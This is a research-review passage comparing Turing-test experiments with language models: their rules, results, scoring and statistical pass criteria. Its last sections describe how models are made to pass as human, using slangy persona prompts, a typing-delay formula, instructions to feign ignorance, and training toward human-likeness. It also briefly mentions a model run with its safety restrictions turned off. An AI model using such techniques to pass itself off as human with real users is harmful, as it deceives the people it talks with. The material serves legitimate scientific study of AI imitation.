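The judges spent an average of 14 minutes on the games with the machine and 24 minutes on the man-woman games. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that a five-minute limit cuts judges off before they have examined the witnesses properly. But judges who were free to go on for longer didn't necessarily need to, because a judge might have spotted the machine in the third minute and carried on to make sure. The researchers found no link between the length of a game and a correct verdict, but with only one wrong verdict against the machine, there was hardly any variation to explain.

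A smaller experiment gave a similar result. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Restrepo Echavarría, 2025) reports ten WhatsApp sessions of about seven minutes each, and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Someone guessing would do that well only about one time in a hundred. Ten sessions are too few to tell whether judges would identify this model 60% of the time in the long run or nearly always.

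### One small model under two sets of rules

Most of these experiments tested different models under different rules, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the rules affected the results. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the rules by keeping the model fixed. They recruited American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

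The "simple" test gave each judge two minutes with one witness and paid a flat 50 cents. In the "enhanced" test, the judge had five minutes to question a person and the machine at the same time. Participants first had to pass a quiz on their instructions. The judge and the human witness worked as a team, and each earned another 50 cents if the verdict was right. Nobody served as both judge and witness.

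Judges were right more often in the enhanced test than in the simple one. Their accuracy rose from 68% (28 of 41) to 93% (27 of 29) when the model had no persona prompt, and from 44% (18 of 41) to 71% (22 of 31) when it had one.

These figures are not directly comparable. In the simple test the hidden witness was always the machine, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%. The 68% and the 44% therefore reflect the judges' suspicion as well as their skill. In the enhanced test a random guess had a 50% chance of being right, however suspicious the judge was. The enhanced test also changed at least five things at once: the number of witnesses, the time, the quiz, the bonus and the help of a cooperative human witness. Because these changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the side-by-side format, though Rahimov and colleagues credit it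 with a large part.

The choice of model limits the result further. Llama 3.2 1B has only about a billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, against 405 billion for the LLaMa model Jones and Bergen used. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced system might do better. Even so, with a persona prompt the small model won 9 of 31 games against a person who had a financial incentive to be recognised as human.

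### A prediction that failed in Finland

Before beginning the study reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the sociologist Otto Segersven and his colleague Pentti Henttonen registered a prediction that a language model would fail in Finnish. They gave several reasons. Developers have much less Finnish than English text to train models on, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns also use AI a great deal, so they might know its style. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

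In May 2026, 36 people completed the experiment online, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. Each participant judged one pair of witnesses, a person and the machine, while serving as the human witness for someone else. The judge typed a question, saw both answers appear together, and gave a provisional verdict before asking the next question. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and the games took between 30 and 100 minutes.

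Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 counted as undecided because the judges had marked them as uncertain. The provisional verdicts were no better, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on style, because many took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human writer, and the model wrote colloquial Finnish well.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to draft the imitator's prompt, including its persona, hoping to make the result depend less on their own skill at prompting. They added one instruction to the draft, which gave the model the length of the person's answer so that it could match it. This removed a clue that judges might have used, and they acknowledge that it may have helped the machine. The platform also hid how fast each witness typed by showing both answers at the same time.

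The judges were right in 17 of the 33 cases they decided (52%), but the sample is so small that similar judges could in the long run be right anywhere from about 35% to 67% of the time. The test does rule out near-perfect detection like that found by Temtsin and colleagues.

### The results together

The table compares the experiments. It leaves out Jones and Bergen's minimal-prompt games and the simple test by Rahimov and colleagues, which had no human witness. "Wins" counts the games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

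| Experiment | Machine | Length of game | Judges | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, student persona | No limit, 14 minutes on average | University members, one game each | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | Ten sessions on WhatsApp | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, no persona | 5 minutes | Online workers, quiz and bonus | 2 of 29 (7%) |
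| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 5 minutes | Online workers, quiz and bonus | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | Up to 5 minutes | Students and online workers, also witnesses | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | Up to 5 minutes | Students and online workers, also witnesses | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | Online workers, also witnesses | 89 of 150 (59%) |
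| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | Online workers, also witnesses | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, persona written by the model | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Finnish volunteers, also witnesses | 16 of 33 (48%), 3 undecided |

### Models and prompts

The results fit the idea that stronger models do better. Judges nearly always caught GPT-4-Turbo, ChatGPT-4 and the one-billion-parameter Llama when it had no persona. The machines that won about half their games or more were much larger than that Llama, and most were newer than the two GPT-4 models. Jones and Bergen attribute the earlier failures to older models.

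A small live test by another team supports this explanation. It was part of a large project reported in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), which appeared first as a preprint and then in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. A Russian news article on the study, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), reports that judges used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges were right in all ten conversations, partly because the model refused to answer certain questions. Its typing speed and the length of its messages were also clues. The researchers then switched to Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions turned off and ran 188 tests with 28 people, and the judges were no longer always right.

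But a strong model is not enough to pass the test. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. For LLaMa the figures were 56% and 38%. The prompt is the only factor whose effect these experiments isolated, since Jones and Bergen changed it while keeping the model, the rules and the two groups of judges the same.

The prompt may have affected the Canterbury result. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's persona was casual and used slang. Judges who expect a chatbot to sound formal might well have found Temtsin's style suspicious, though nobody has tried the two prompts on the same model. The Canterbury prompt also asked GPT-4-Turbo to pause before answering. A language model produces only text, so this instruction would have had no effect unless the software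 added the delay.

In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the closest match to Canterbury's GPT-4-Turbo is GPT-4o with the minimal prompt, a later model from the same family that also had no slang-using character. GPT-4o won 9 of 54 games (17%) among Jones and Bergen's students, while GPT-4-Turbo won 1 of 37 (3%) at Canterbury. The two teams disagree much less than their papers' titles suggest, since in both experiments student judges usually recognized a GPT-4-family model as a machine when it had no well-chosen persona.

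In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from people with a prompt. The Finnish result supports this, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt after a short request. However, Jones and Bergen chose their persona because it had done best in a preliminary study. The 73% comes from new games, so luck in the preliminary study does not explain it, but it reflects GPT-4.5's performance with the best of several prompts rather than a typical one.

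### Time

Temtsin and colleagues think the lack of a time limit was important to their result. Rahimov and colleagues agree and suggest that longer conversations gave the judges at Canterbury more evidence. The table gives little support to the idea that longer conversations help judges. Judges caught ChatGPT-4 in seven-minute sessions and the small Llama in five-minute ones, while GPT-5 won most of its fifteen-minute games and ChatGPT 5.2 remained competitive for up to 100 minutes.

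A game's length is also a poor measure of how closely a judge questions a witness. The Finnish games lasted at least half an hour, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average because they were also answering someone else's questions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a judge sent each witness roughly four messages, and in the fifteen-minute games about eleven.

The drop in LLaMa's win rate between the five-minute and fifteen-minute games suggests that time helps judges somewhat. Jones and Bergen also found that, within the shorter games, judges who took longer did better against LLaMa, though not against the machines overall. Even if extra time caused the whole nine-point drop, that is much too small to explain the gap between 73% and 3%.

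### Motivation and attention

ELIZA's results give some idea of how alert the judges were. Online workers in the five-minute games picked ELIZA over a real person 27% of the time, while at Canterbury one judge in 37 picked GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable program. Since the weaker program did better, the judges at Canterbury must have been more careful, or the conditions there must have made the machine easier to recognise.

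Rahimov and colleagues also call the 2025 preprint's experiment unreliable because about a quarter of the verdicts favour ELIZA, and they blame the lack of a quiz and of any bonus for a correct answer. Jones and Bergen point out that, as in their 2023 study, some judges picked ELIZA because it was ruder than they expected an AI system to be, so a vote for ELIZA did not always mean that the judge was inattentive.

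A bonus does not seem to be necessary for good judging. The judges at Canterbury received none and did better than Rahimov and colleagues' workers, who were offered one. But the Canterbury judges came in person at an agreed time to play a single game while an experimenter watched, and someone playing eight rounds on a website may care less. No experiment has compared a bonus with no bonus for the same model and the same judges, so the size of a bonus's effect is unknown.

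Rahimov and colleagues also criticise two-party results in which judges do worse than chance. They argue that a machine should never outperform people in such a test, and that a score like that means something went wrong with the experiment. This doesn't follow, because judges with outdated ideas about AI can do worse than chance in an experiment that works as planned. The Finnish judges who treated colloquial language as a sign of a human writer, for example, were wrong far more often than right.

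### Judges who also serve as witnesses

Each participant had a single role at Canterbury and in the tests by Rahimov and colleagues, but both roles in the experiments by Jones and Bergen and by Segersven and Henttonen. Rahimov and colleagues worry that someone who plays several rounds will look for the signs that gave away the last machine and so miss a different machine. They also think that getting the instructions for both roles at once may confuse participants. They note that judges in the preprint became less accurate as they played more games, although practice should have made them better. The published version reports an effect of the number of games among the online workers but not among the students.

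Playing both roles could also weaken the human witness and so help the machine, because someone trying to work out which of two strangers is a machine has less attention left for sounding human to a third. But participants who have been witnesses may learn what judges look for.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Everyone, including the models, then judged which of the others were human, without knowing how many were. Some models passed for human at times. Because everyone was both judging and being judged, the experiment cannot show whether having both roles made the judging worse.

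### What judge and witness have in common

People who live in the same place or belong to the same group can ask each other things an outsider would not know, such as where students eat lunch on campus or what the latest slang means. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be why their students did better than the online workers, who had less in common. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games. Its prompt included the current list of psychology courses, which would have helped it with some of the questions. The only local information GPT-4-Turbo had at Canterbury was the name of the university and the city.

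Segersven and Henttonen argue that a test result depends partly on whether the human participants share clear signs of group membership and whether they know what AI systems can do. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The Finnish judges shared a language and a country, but a shared country is a much looser bond than a sport learned through physical practice.

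In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one author's private messages to build a system that imitated that author, and asked 20 of the author's friends and colleagues to judge. In 20 rounds, the judge chatted with both the author and the machine for up to ten minutes, and 13 judges picked the author. In 10 more rounds, the machine competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, and the judge picked the machine 7 times.

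Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The rules also kept the judges from fully using what they knew about their friends. Each round had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because a question about last year's birthday present would have exposed the machine immediately. So the experiment shows that a machine can imitate a friend's manner quite well when the conversation avoids details of the friend's life.

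### Causes that the experiments cannot separate

Several of these differences occur together. The tests in which each participant had one role also used older or very small models, while the tests in which everyone both judged and served as a witness used most of the strongest models. The table would look much the same whether the machines succeeded because the models were newer, because double roles made the people worse at the game, or both. The effect of the prompt is also hard to isolate when comparing teams, since each team wrote its own prompt or let the model write it.

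Jones and Bergen's data give fairly strong evidence that, within a single experiment, adding a persona prompt changed GPT-4.5 from a machine that judges usually caught into one that they usually picked as the human over the real person. The effects of offering a bonus, giving each participant a single role and letting judges choose when to stop remain unknown for any strong model.

An experimenter could settle much of this by running one strong model with one prompt under both the San Diego and the Canterbury rules. GPT-4.5, which has the highest score in the table, is no longer available. LLaMa-3.1-405B would be a better choice because Meta published the model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can still run the same version that Jones and Bergen tested.

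## What score counts as a pass

Experimenters have no common pass mark, so two teams could run the same model under the same rules and disagree about whether it had passed. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona prompt won 45% of its games with students (49 of 108). It passed by the rule they had registered in advance, but it would have failed if they had required a win rate reliably above 50%.

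Experimenters have used or proposed five scoring rules:

- The machine fools at least 30% of the judges.
- The machine's win rate is not significantly below 50%.
- Judges do no better against the machine than they do in Turing's man-woman game.
- The machine's win rate is significantly above 50%.
- The identification ratio, which is right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts, does not differ significantly from zero.

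By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20.

The table applies these rules to the previous section's results. It omits the man-woman rule because only one team ran that game. Outside Finland, the ratio counts every verdict as decided.

| Machine and judges | Wins | Identification ratio | At least 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% |
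|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, Canterbury | 1 of 37 (3%) | 0.95 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| ELIZA, online workers | 20 of 73 (27%) | 0.45 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt, online workers | 32 of 76 (42%) | 0.16 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LLaMa, persona, students | 49 of 108 (45%) | 0.09 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 16 of 33 (48%) | 0.03 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
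| LLaMa, persona, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 (56%) | −0.11 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 (59%) | −0.19 | Pass | Pass | Borderline |
| GPT-4.5, persona, both groups | 185 of 254 (73%) | −0.46 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### The 30% rule

The 30% rule comes from a misreading of Turing's forecast, and Jones and Bergen call the figure arbitrary. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), which proposes a test in which machines also act as judges, calls it too low. Even ELIZA came within two wins of 30% in its 73 games with the online workers.

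Researchers still use the 30% rule. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) reports an experiment at a science forum, where 60 visitors tried to tell whether writing about artworks came from human critics or a language model. They were right 51.4% of the time, which is close to guessing, but the paper also compares the result with "Turing's original benchmark of 30%".

In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a critique of Restrepo Echavarría's paper of the same name, Giunti (2025) uses the 30% figure more sensibly. He separates absolute criteria from relative ones, which measure how close a machine comes to passing. His absolute criterion is a 50% win rate, so a machine with a 30% win rate is 60% of the way there.

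The 50% mark suits only the three-party test. In a two-party test, it is fairer to compare how often judges call the machine human with how often they call real people human. *The Meta-Turing Test* suggests that a machine should pass the two-party test only if no judge identifies it as a machine, but concedes that this may be too strict and that fooling 90% of judges might be enough. Real people would have failed either standard in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, where judges called them human only 67% of the time.

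### The man-woman game as the standard

Copeland's reading has the advantage of coming from Turing's own question. It also makes the contest fairer, as Jones and Bergen noted in 2023, because the man has to deceive the judge just as the machine does. But a judge who thinks the question is about men and women may not look for a machine.

The standard also depends on how well a particular group of men can pass as women, which need not be related to how well a machine can pass as a person. In Temtsin and colleagues' experiment, the men won 21 of 37 games (57%). If that score were taken literally as the pass mark, a perfect imitation of a person would fail, because it should win only about half its games against people. Recruiting men who were worse at passing as women would lower the standard.

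In practice, an experimenter would check whether the two results differ significantly, which is a lenient standard with so few games. GPT-4-Turbo won one game, so it failed by any standard. But a machine that won about 14 of 37 games would not have differed significantly from the men, who won 21.

### The identification ratio

Sociologists who study imitation games between people use the identification ratio, and Segersven and Henttonen applied it to their Finnish test. The ratio runs from 1, when every verdict is right, to −1, when every verdict is wrong, and is 0 when right and wrong verdicts are equal in number. Their judges gave 17 right final verdicts, 16 wrong ones, and 3 that counted as undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03.

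When every verdict counts as decided, the ratio gives the same information as the win rate. The two differ only when some judges are unsure, because the ratio counts their choices as undecided, which moves it towards zero. If 20 judges were right, 5 wrong and 11 unsure, the ratio would be (20 − 5)/36, or 0.42, although four in five of the judges with any confidence were right.

A ratio near zero can also hide errors that cancel out. Over all 178 rounds of the Finnish test the ratio was −0.02, but it was −0.35 in rounds where judges relied on language and style and 0.29 in rounds where they probed for known limits of AI systems. Some judges were using a good method and others a bad one, and their results averaged close to what guessing would give.

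### Failing to find a difference

Most recent claims of a pass rely on the rule that the machine's win rate must be "not significantly below 50%". Meeting this rule is weak evidence that judges cannot tell the machine from a person. Among the students, for example, LLaMa won 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Judges who guessed would give a machine 49 wins or fewer about one time in five, so the shortfall could easily be luck, but it could also be real. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so students like these might in the long run pick the machine slightly more often than the person, or identify it correctly 64% of the time.

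A test of this kind will often miss a real difference. A machine that judges would identify 60% of the time in the long run, for a win rate of 40%, would still pass a conventional statistical test over 108 games about one time in three.

Smaller experiments make passing easier. In a series of ten games, a machine that won only two would pass, because judges guessing at random would give it two or fewer wins slightly more than one time in 20. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), on whether shrinking a model changes its accuracy, makes the same point about claims that two models perform equally well, because a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference between them.

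Very large experiments create the opposite problem, because a machine can fail even if it is very hard to tell from a person. A machine with a long-run win rate of 48% would almost certainly score significantly below 50% over 10,000 games. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids significance tests because, with more than 11,000 trials, even an effect far too small to matter could be significant.

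A machine's chance of passing depends on how many games the experimenters run as well as on how well it imitates people, and a team that wanted its model to pass would do best to run few games.

### What an equivalence test would need

The standard way to show that a win rate is effectively 50% is an equivalence test. The experimenters first choose a margin, the largest departure from 50% that they would treat as negligible. They then run two tests, one of whether the win rate is above 50% minus the margin and one of whether it is below 50% plus the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the data support equality to within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the win rate, which leaves out 5% at each end, lies entirely within that range.

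Two sets of ratings can differ significantly and still count as equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested whether ratings of sound adjusted by two models were equivalent, using a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero, so there probably was a difference, but the whole interval falls within the margin, so the ratings count as equivalent.

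For LLaMa among the students, the 90% interval runs from about 37.5% to 53%. With a margin of 10 points, the interval would have to lie between 40% and 60%, so LLaMa would fail. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin its data support instead of choosing one. The same calculation gives 12.5 points for LLaMa and about 16 for ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland. None of the passes in the table supports equality to within 10 points.

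The number of games needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. These figures assume that the machine's long-run win rate is exactly 50% and that the experimenters want a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is within the margin.

| Margin | Win rates treated as equal to 50% | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% to 70% | About 55 |
| 10 points | 40% to 60% | About 215 |
| 5 points | 45% to 55% | About 860 |
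| 3 points | 47% to 53% | About 2,400 |
| 1 point | 49% to 51% | About 21,400 |

Jones and Bergen ran at most 254 five-minute games with any one machine, which is enough for a margin of 10 points but far too few for 5. The requirement also grows if the machine's long-run win rate is slightly off the mark. At 48%, a margin of 5 points would need about 1,700 games. The man-woman rule requires even more games for a given margin, because both rates are uncertain. A margin of 10 points would take about 430 games of each kind, compared with the 37 of each played at Canterbury.

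Turing's paper does not set a margin. His forecast allows a generous shortfall of 20 points. A margin of 5 points is closer to what most people mean by "cannot tell the difference", though even a small edge adds up if a judge can question the same witness many times.

An experimenter who only wants to know whether a machine convinces people it is human at least as often as a real person does can drop the upper limit. This one-sided test needs only about 155 games with a margin of 10 points. GPT-4.5 with the persona passes it easily, and so do GPT-5 and LLaMa in the fifteen-minute games. LLaMa among the students and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland do not, because their lower limits fall below 40% with so few games.

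### ELIZA as a check on the judges

More games would not help if the judges were not trying. Judges who picked at random would give any machine a win rate of 50%, and with enough games it would pass an equivalence test as equal to a person. Jones and Bergen trace the general worry to the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who objected in 1995 that passing the test means confirming that no difference exists. A sceptic can always reply that the experimenters did not look hard enough.

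Jones and Bergen kept the safeguard from their 2024 study, counting a pass only if the same judges reliably identified ELIZA as a machine. The judges did so in both groups and in the fifteen-minute games.

This rules out a panel made up entirely of guessers, but not one with many guessers. If attentive judges never picked ELIZA and the rest guessed at random, ELIZA's 27% among the online workers would mean that as many as 55% of them were guessing. The true share is probably lower, since some judges had a reason for picking ELIZA, such as its rudeness. But any guessers pull the win rate towards 50%, which raises the score of a machine that attentive judges usually catch. With 55% of the panel guessing, a machine that attentive judges picked 40% of the time would score about 45%.

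Guessing cannot explain a score of 73%, because judges who guess pull the score toward 50%. Inattentive judges would therefore have made GPT-4.5 look less convincing than it was, although Rahimov and colleagues treat the votes for ELIZA as a reason to distrust the whole experiment. On the same assumptions, up to 37% of the students were guessing. If that many were, the attentive ones must have picked GPT-4.5 about 80% of the time to produce its score of 69% among students.

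ELIZA is also so unlike a person that catching it is little evidence that judges would notice subtler differences. A better check would include a machine that judges are known to catch about 60% of the time. If the panel failed to catch that machine, a pass by a stronger model would mean little. Segersven and Henttonen had no weak machine for comparison, and they acknowledge that the ratio alone cannot distinguish skilful imitation from poor judging.

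### Scores above 50%

Requiring a win rate significantly above 50% avoids having to prove a null result, because the experimenters have to find a difference. Jones and Bergen raised the idea in 2023 as a more conservative standard, and in 2026 they tested it as a stronger hypothesis. GPT-4.5 with the persona met it in both groups of judges. But a perfect imitation of a person would meet this standard only by luck, because it requires a machine to be more convincing than people rather than indistinguishable from them.

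A win rate of 73% shows that the judges' verdicts carried information about which witness was the machine. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine in 185 of 254 games, almost matching the judges' 77% accuracy against ELIZA.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, observed such a reversal in a machine judge. They collected answers to questions about short stories from people and from GPT-4, then showed GPT-4 one of each and had it pick. On a scale where 0 means guessing and a negative number means being systematically wrong, it scored 0.79 when asked to pick the AI's answer and −1.11 when asked to pick the person's. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer, and in both tasks it relied heavily on length, favoring the longer answer even when it was looking for the person's.

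Under all the scoring rules, a score near 50%, no better than chance, can have either of two causes that Zhao and colleagues distinguish. The two sets of messages may really be alike, or they may differ and the judges miss or misread the difference. The visitors at the science forum were right about half the time overall, but for a critique by the nineteenth-century writer Théophile Gautier they chose the model's text significantly more often than his. Many took his subtle remarks for a machine's failure to see the picture properly.

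Rahimov and colleagues' complaint about scores above 50% concerned the two-party test of GPT-4. In that test, a perfect copy of the human witnesses would have scored 67%, so 50% was not the ceiling. In a three-party test, a perfect copy would not exceed 50% in the long run, but a higher score may mean only that the machine differed from its human opponents in a way that judges found appealing.

Jones and Bergen accept that a score so far from 50% might look like a failure of indistinguishability. They reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, one might win more often because of personality or manner of expression, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. On their view, a successful machine need only seem more human than most people, just as it might write better poetry or code than they do.

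The first half of this reply is convincing. A charming person might well win 73% of games against strangers, so a high score is still within the human range. The comparison with poetry is weaker, because a machine that wrote better poems than most people would be easy to tell apart from them. The reply supports the claim that GPT-4.5 could pass for some particular person, but not the claim that judges could not tell it from the people it played against.

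### What games between two people would settle

An experiment could test whether any real person scores like GPT-4.5. Each judge would question two people, believing that one was a machine, and then choose the human. The average win rate would be 50%, since every game has one winner and one loser, so the useful result would be how much individuals differ. If one person in ten regularly won 73% of their games, as GPT-4.5 did, the model would look like a persuasive person. If nobody came close, its high win rate would itself be a sign that it was a machine.

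Measuring an individual's win rate would take many games per person. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, each participant was a witness only four times, which is far too few. Fifty games would measure the rate to within about 14 points. Having twenty people play fifty games each would take 500 games, about half as many as Jones and Bergen ran.

A second group of people could play the game while following the persona prompt. If they too won about 73% of their games against people without instructions, the persona would explain GPT-4.5's score, and a judge who reversed every verdict would be detecting the persona rather than the machine. If they won only about half, the model must have been doing something its instructions alone do not explain.

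## How a language model is made to seem human

A machine witness in a modern Turing test consists of a language model, written instructions, and software that controls when its replies reach the judge. Jones and Bergen doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing only the instructions, so a large part of the imitation comes from what the experimenters write.

Each time the judge sends a message of up to 300 characters, the software gives the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory between messages. The software then waits several seconds before displaying the model's reply, as if someone had been typing.

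### The character

For their three-party tests, the researchers had the models play a quiet 19-year-old who knows internet culture. The character gives short replies, uses slang, leaves out full stops and knows little about the world.

This teenager was adapted from a character code-named Dragon in Jones and Bergen's 2023 web test. They told the model that it had heard about the game on TikTok and wasn't really going to try to convince anyone. They also told it to type mostly in lower case, misspell words as if in a hurry, and never write a full sentence when a word or two would do. It could occasionally use "bet" or "fr", but never dated slang such as "innit". Much of the prompt was meant to prevent overacting, with instructions to show the personality subtly and to go easy on slang and spelling errors early in a conversation with a stranger.

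The warnings were sensible. When judges in the 2024 study decided that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a real person was a machine, their most common reasons were that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality.

The researchers developed these instructions by trial and error, revising them after reading transcripts and verdicts. In 2023 they also tested changes one at a time. Asking for more spelling and grammar mistakes increased how often the model was judged human in all three comparisons, for instance from 35% to 50% with the Dragon prompt. This evidence is weak because one of the other gains was only four points and the third came from a version that played just 16 games. Changing how randomly the model chose its words had no consistent effect.

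The researchers chose the best of five prompts for the three-party experiments, so the persona already contained a good deal of information about what human judges find convincing, which the model did not have to infer.

### Facts the model could not know

A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it has no surroundings to describe. Both prompts in the three-party test filled some of these gaps with recent news and facts that the participants had in common, such as their pay or class schedule. This information cannot explain why the persona made such a difference, because GPT-4.5 received it with either prompt.

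In 2024, Jones and Bergen also gave the model a made-up identity at the start of each game. The software picked a name from the 100 most common male and female names in the United States, then an American city. It favoured cities that had sent many visitors to the earlier website and those where people were likely to be free at that hour. It also gave the model the time and a list of languages that someone in that city might speak. A judge who asked where the witness lived would get an answer that was plausible for the time of day.

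### The delay

A model can produce a sentence faster than anyone can type it, and in the phone-app test of GPT-3.5 Turbo its typing speed helped to give it away. Jones and Bergen's software holds each reply back for a time that depends on the length of the messages:

delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the judge's message) + thinking time

The software times each reply as if the model read the judge's message at about 400 words a minute and typed its answer at about 40. It adds a random thinking time that averages about 0.6 seconds. It also varies the reading and typing speeds slightly, so that messages of equal length don't always take equally long.

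Suppose the judge sends 60 characters and the model answers with 30. Typing adds 9 seconds to the delay and reading adds 1.8. With the fixed second and the thinking time, the reply appears after about 12 seconds. A reply of the full 300 characters would take more than a minute and a half, nearly a third of a five-minute game, so the time limit is another reason to keep replies short.

The 2023 delay formula had no term for reading time, but it seems to have worked well enough. Judges cited slow replies as a reason for a "human" verdict about equally often for people and for machines. The software also showed a typing animation for both, and matched the wait before a game with a machine to the recent average wait for a game with a person, so that judges could not use these cues to identify the machine before reading its first message.

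Judges interpret a pause according to what they already suspect. One judge in the 2024 study was completely confident that GPT-4 was a person because the judge thought it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa. Another was equally confident that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies took so long.

### Feigned ignorance

A machine can reveal itself by knowing too much as well as by knowing too little. In the three-party games, verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

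Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. A large language model has to hide much more, because it can translate dozens of languages and discuss most subjects better than a typical human witness. In 2024 the researchers told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, "especially about languages and maths". Languages matter here because judges in the 2023 test were particularly good at telling humans from machines when they wrote in a language other than English. Few of the human witnesses could have replied in whatever language a judge chose, but a model will do so unless told not to.

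The model must seem ignorant of only some things. A student who cannot name a psychology course on offer is as suspicious as one who can recite the kings of Denmark, so the experimenters gave the model extra information about some things, such as the news and the class schedule, and told it to conceal what it knew about almost everything else.

### Why the goal alone was not enough

The minimal prompt told GPT-4.5 to seem human, but the model won only 36% of its games with it. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, polite and thorough, and a model told only to seem human apparently keeps many of those habits. The persona prompt replaces thorough answers with short ones and politeness with slang.

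How much the persona prompt helps depends on the judges. Students usually identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa as AI when the models had only the minimal prompt, but online workers did not do reliably better than chance against either. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so their data don't show whether a newer model needs it less.

The Finnish experiment, in which ChatGPT 5.2 did well with a persona it had drafted itself, suggests that it might. Perhaps a model creates a more convincing character when it plans one as a separate task than when it improvises one in its first message. This is a guess, because the model, the language and the rules all differed from those in San Diego.

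### Training human-likeness into a model

An experimenter can also change the model itself. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used old Turing tests to identify the signs that distinguish people from machines, turned those signs into a score, and trained models to raise it.

The researchers started with 1,116 games that Jones and Bergen had released and removed any in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words. In the remaining 557, the original judges had been right 54.6% of the time. The researchers showed each pair of conversations to several language models and asked which witness was human, and why. GPT-5 was right most often, 64.8% of the time, so they kept its 2,735 reasons, grouped the similar ones and condensed them into 32 statements about how a witness writes.

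GPT-5 then rated every conversation on each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to give each statement a weight that reflects how it helps to separate people from machines. A conversation's score is each rating multiplied by its weight, added up, plus a constant. Keeping only the 16 statements with the largest weights, they could label 77% of conversations correctly. These are some of the 16:

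| Statement about the witness | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 |
| Makes small typos and uses uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
| Types in lower case | 0.47 |
| Uses slang and abbreviations naturally | −0.22 |
| Makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

If the other ratings stay the same, one extra point for brevity roughly quadruples the odds that the witness is a person. The negative weights are surprising, since GPT-5 had offered all these traits as signs of a human. Hasan and colleagues explain that the weights reflect what separated people from machines in these particular games. Many of the machines had been playing Jones and Bergen's slangy teenager, which may be why slang slightly lowers the odds that a witness is human. The statements also overlap, so no single weight means much by itself.

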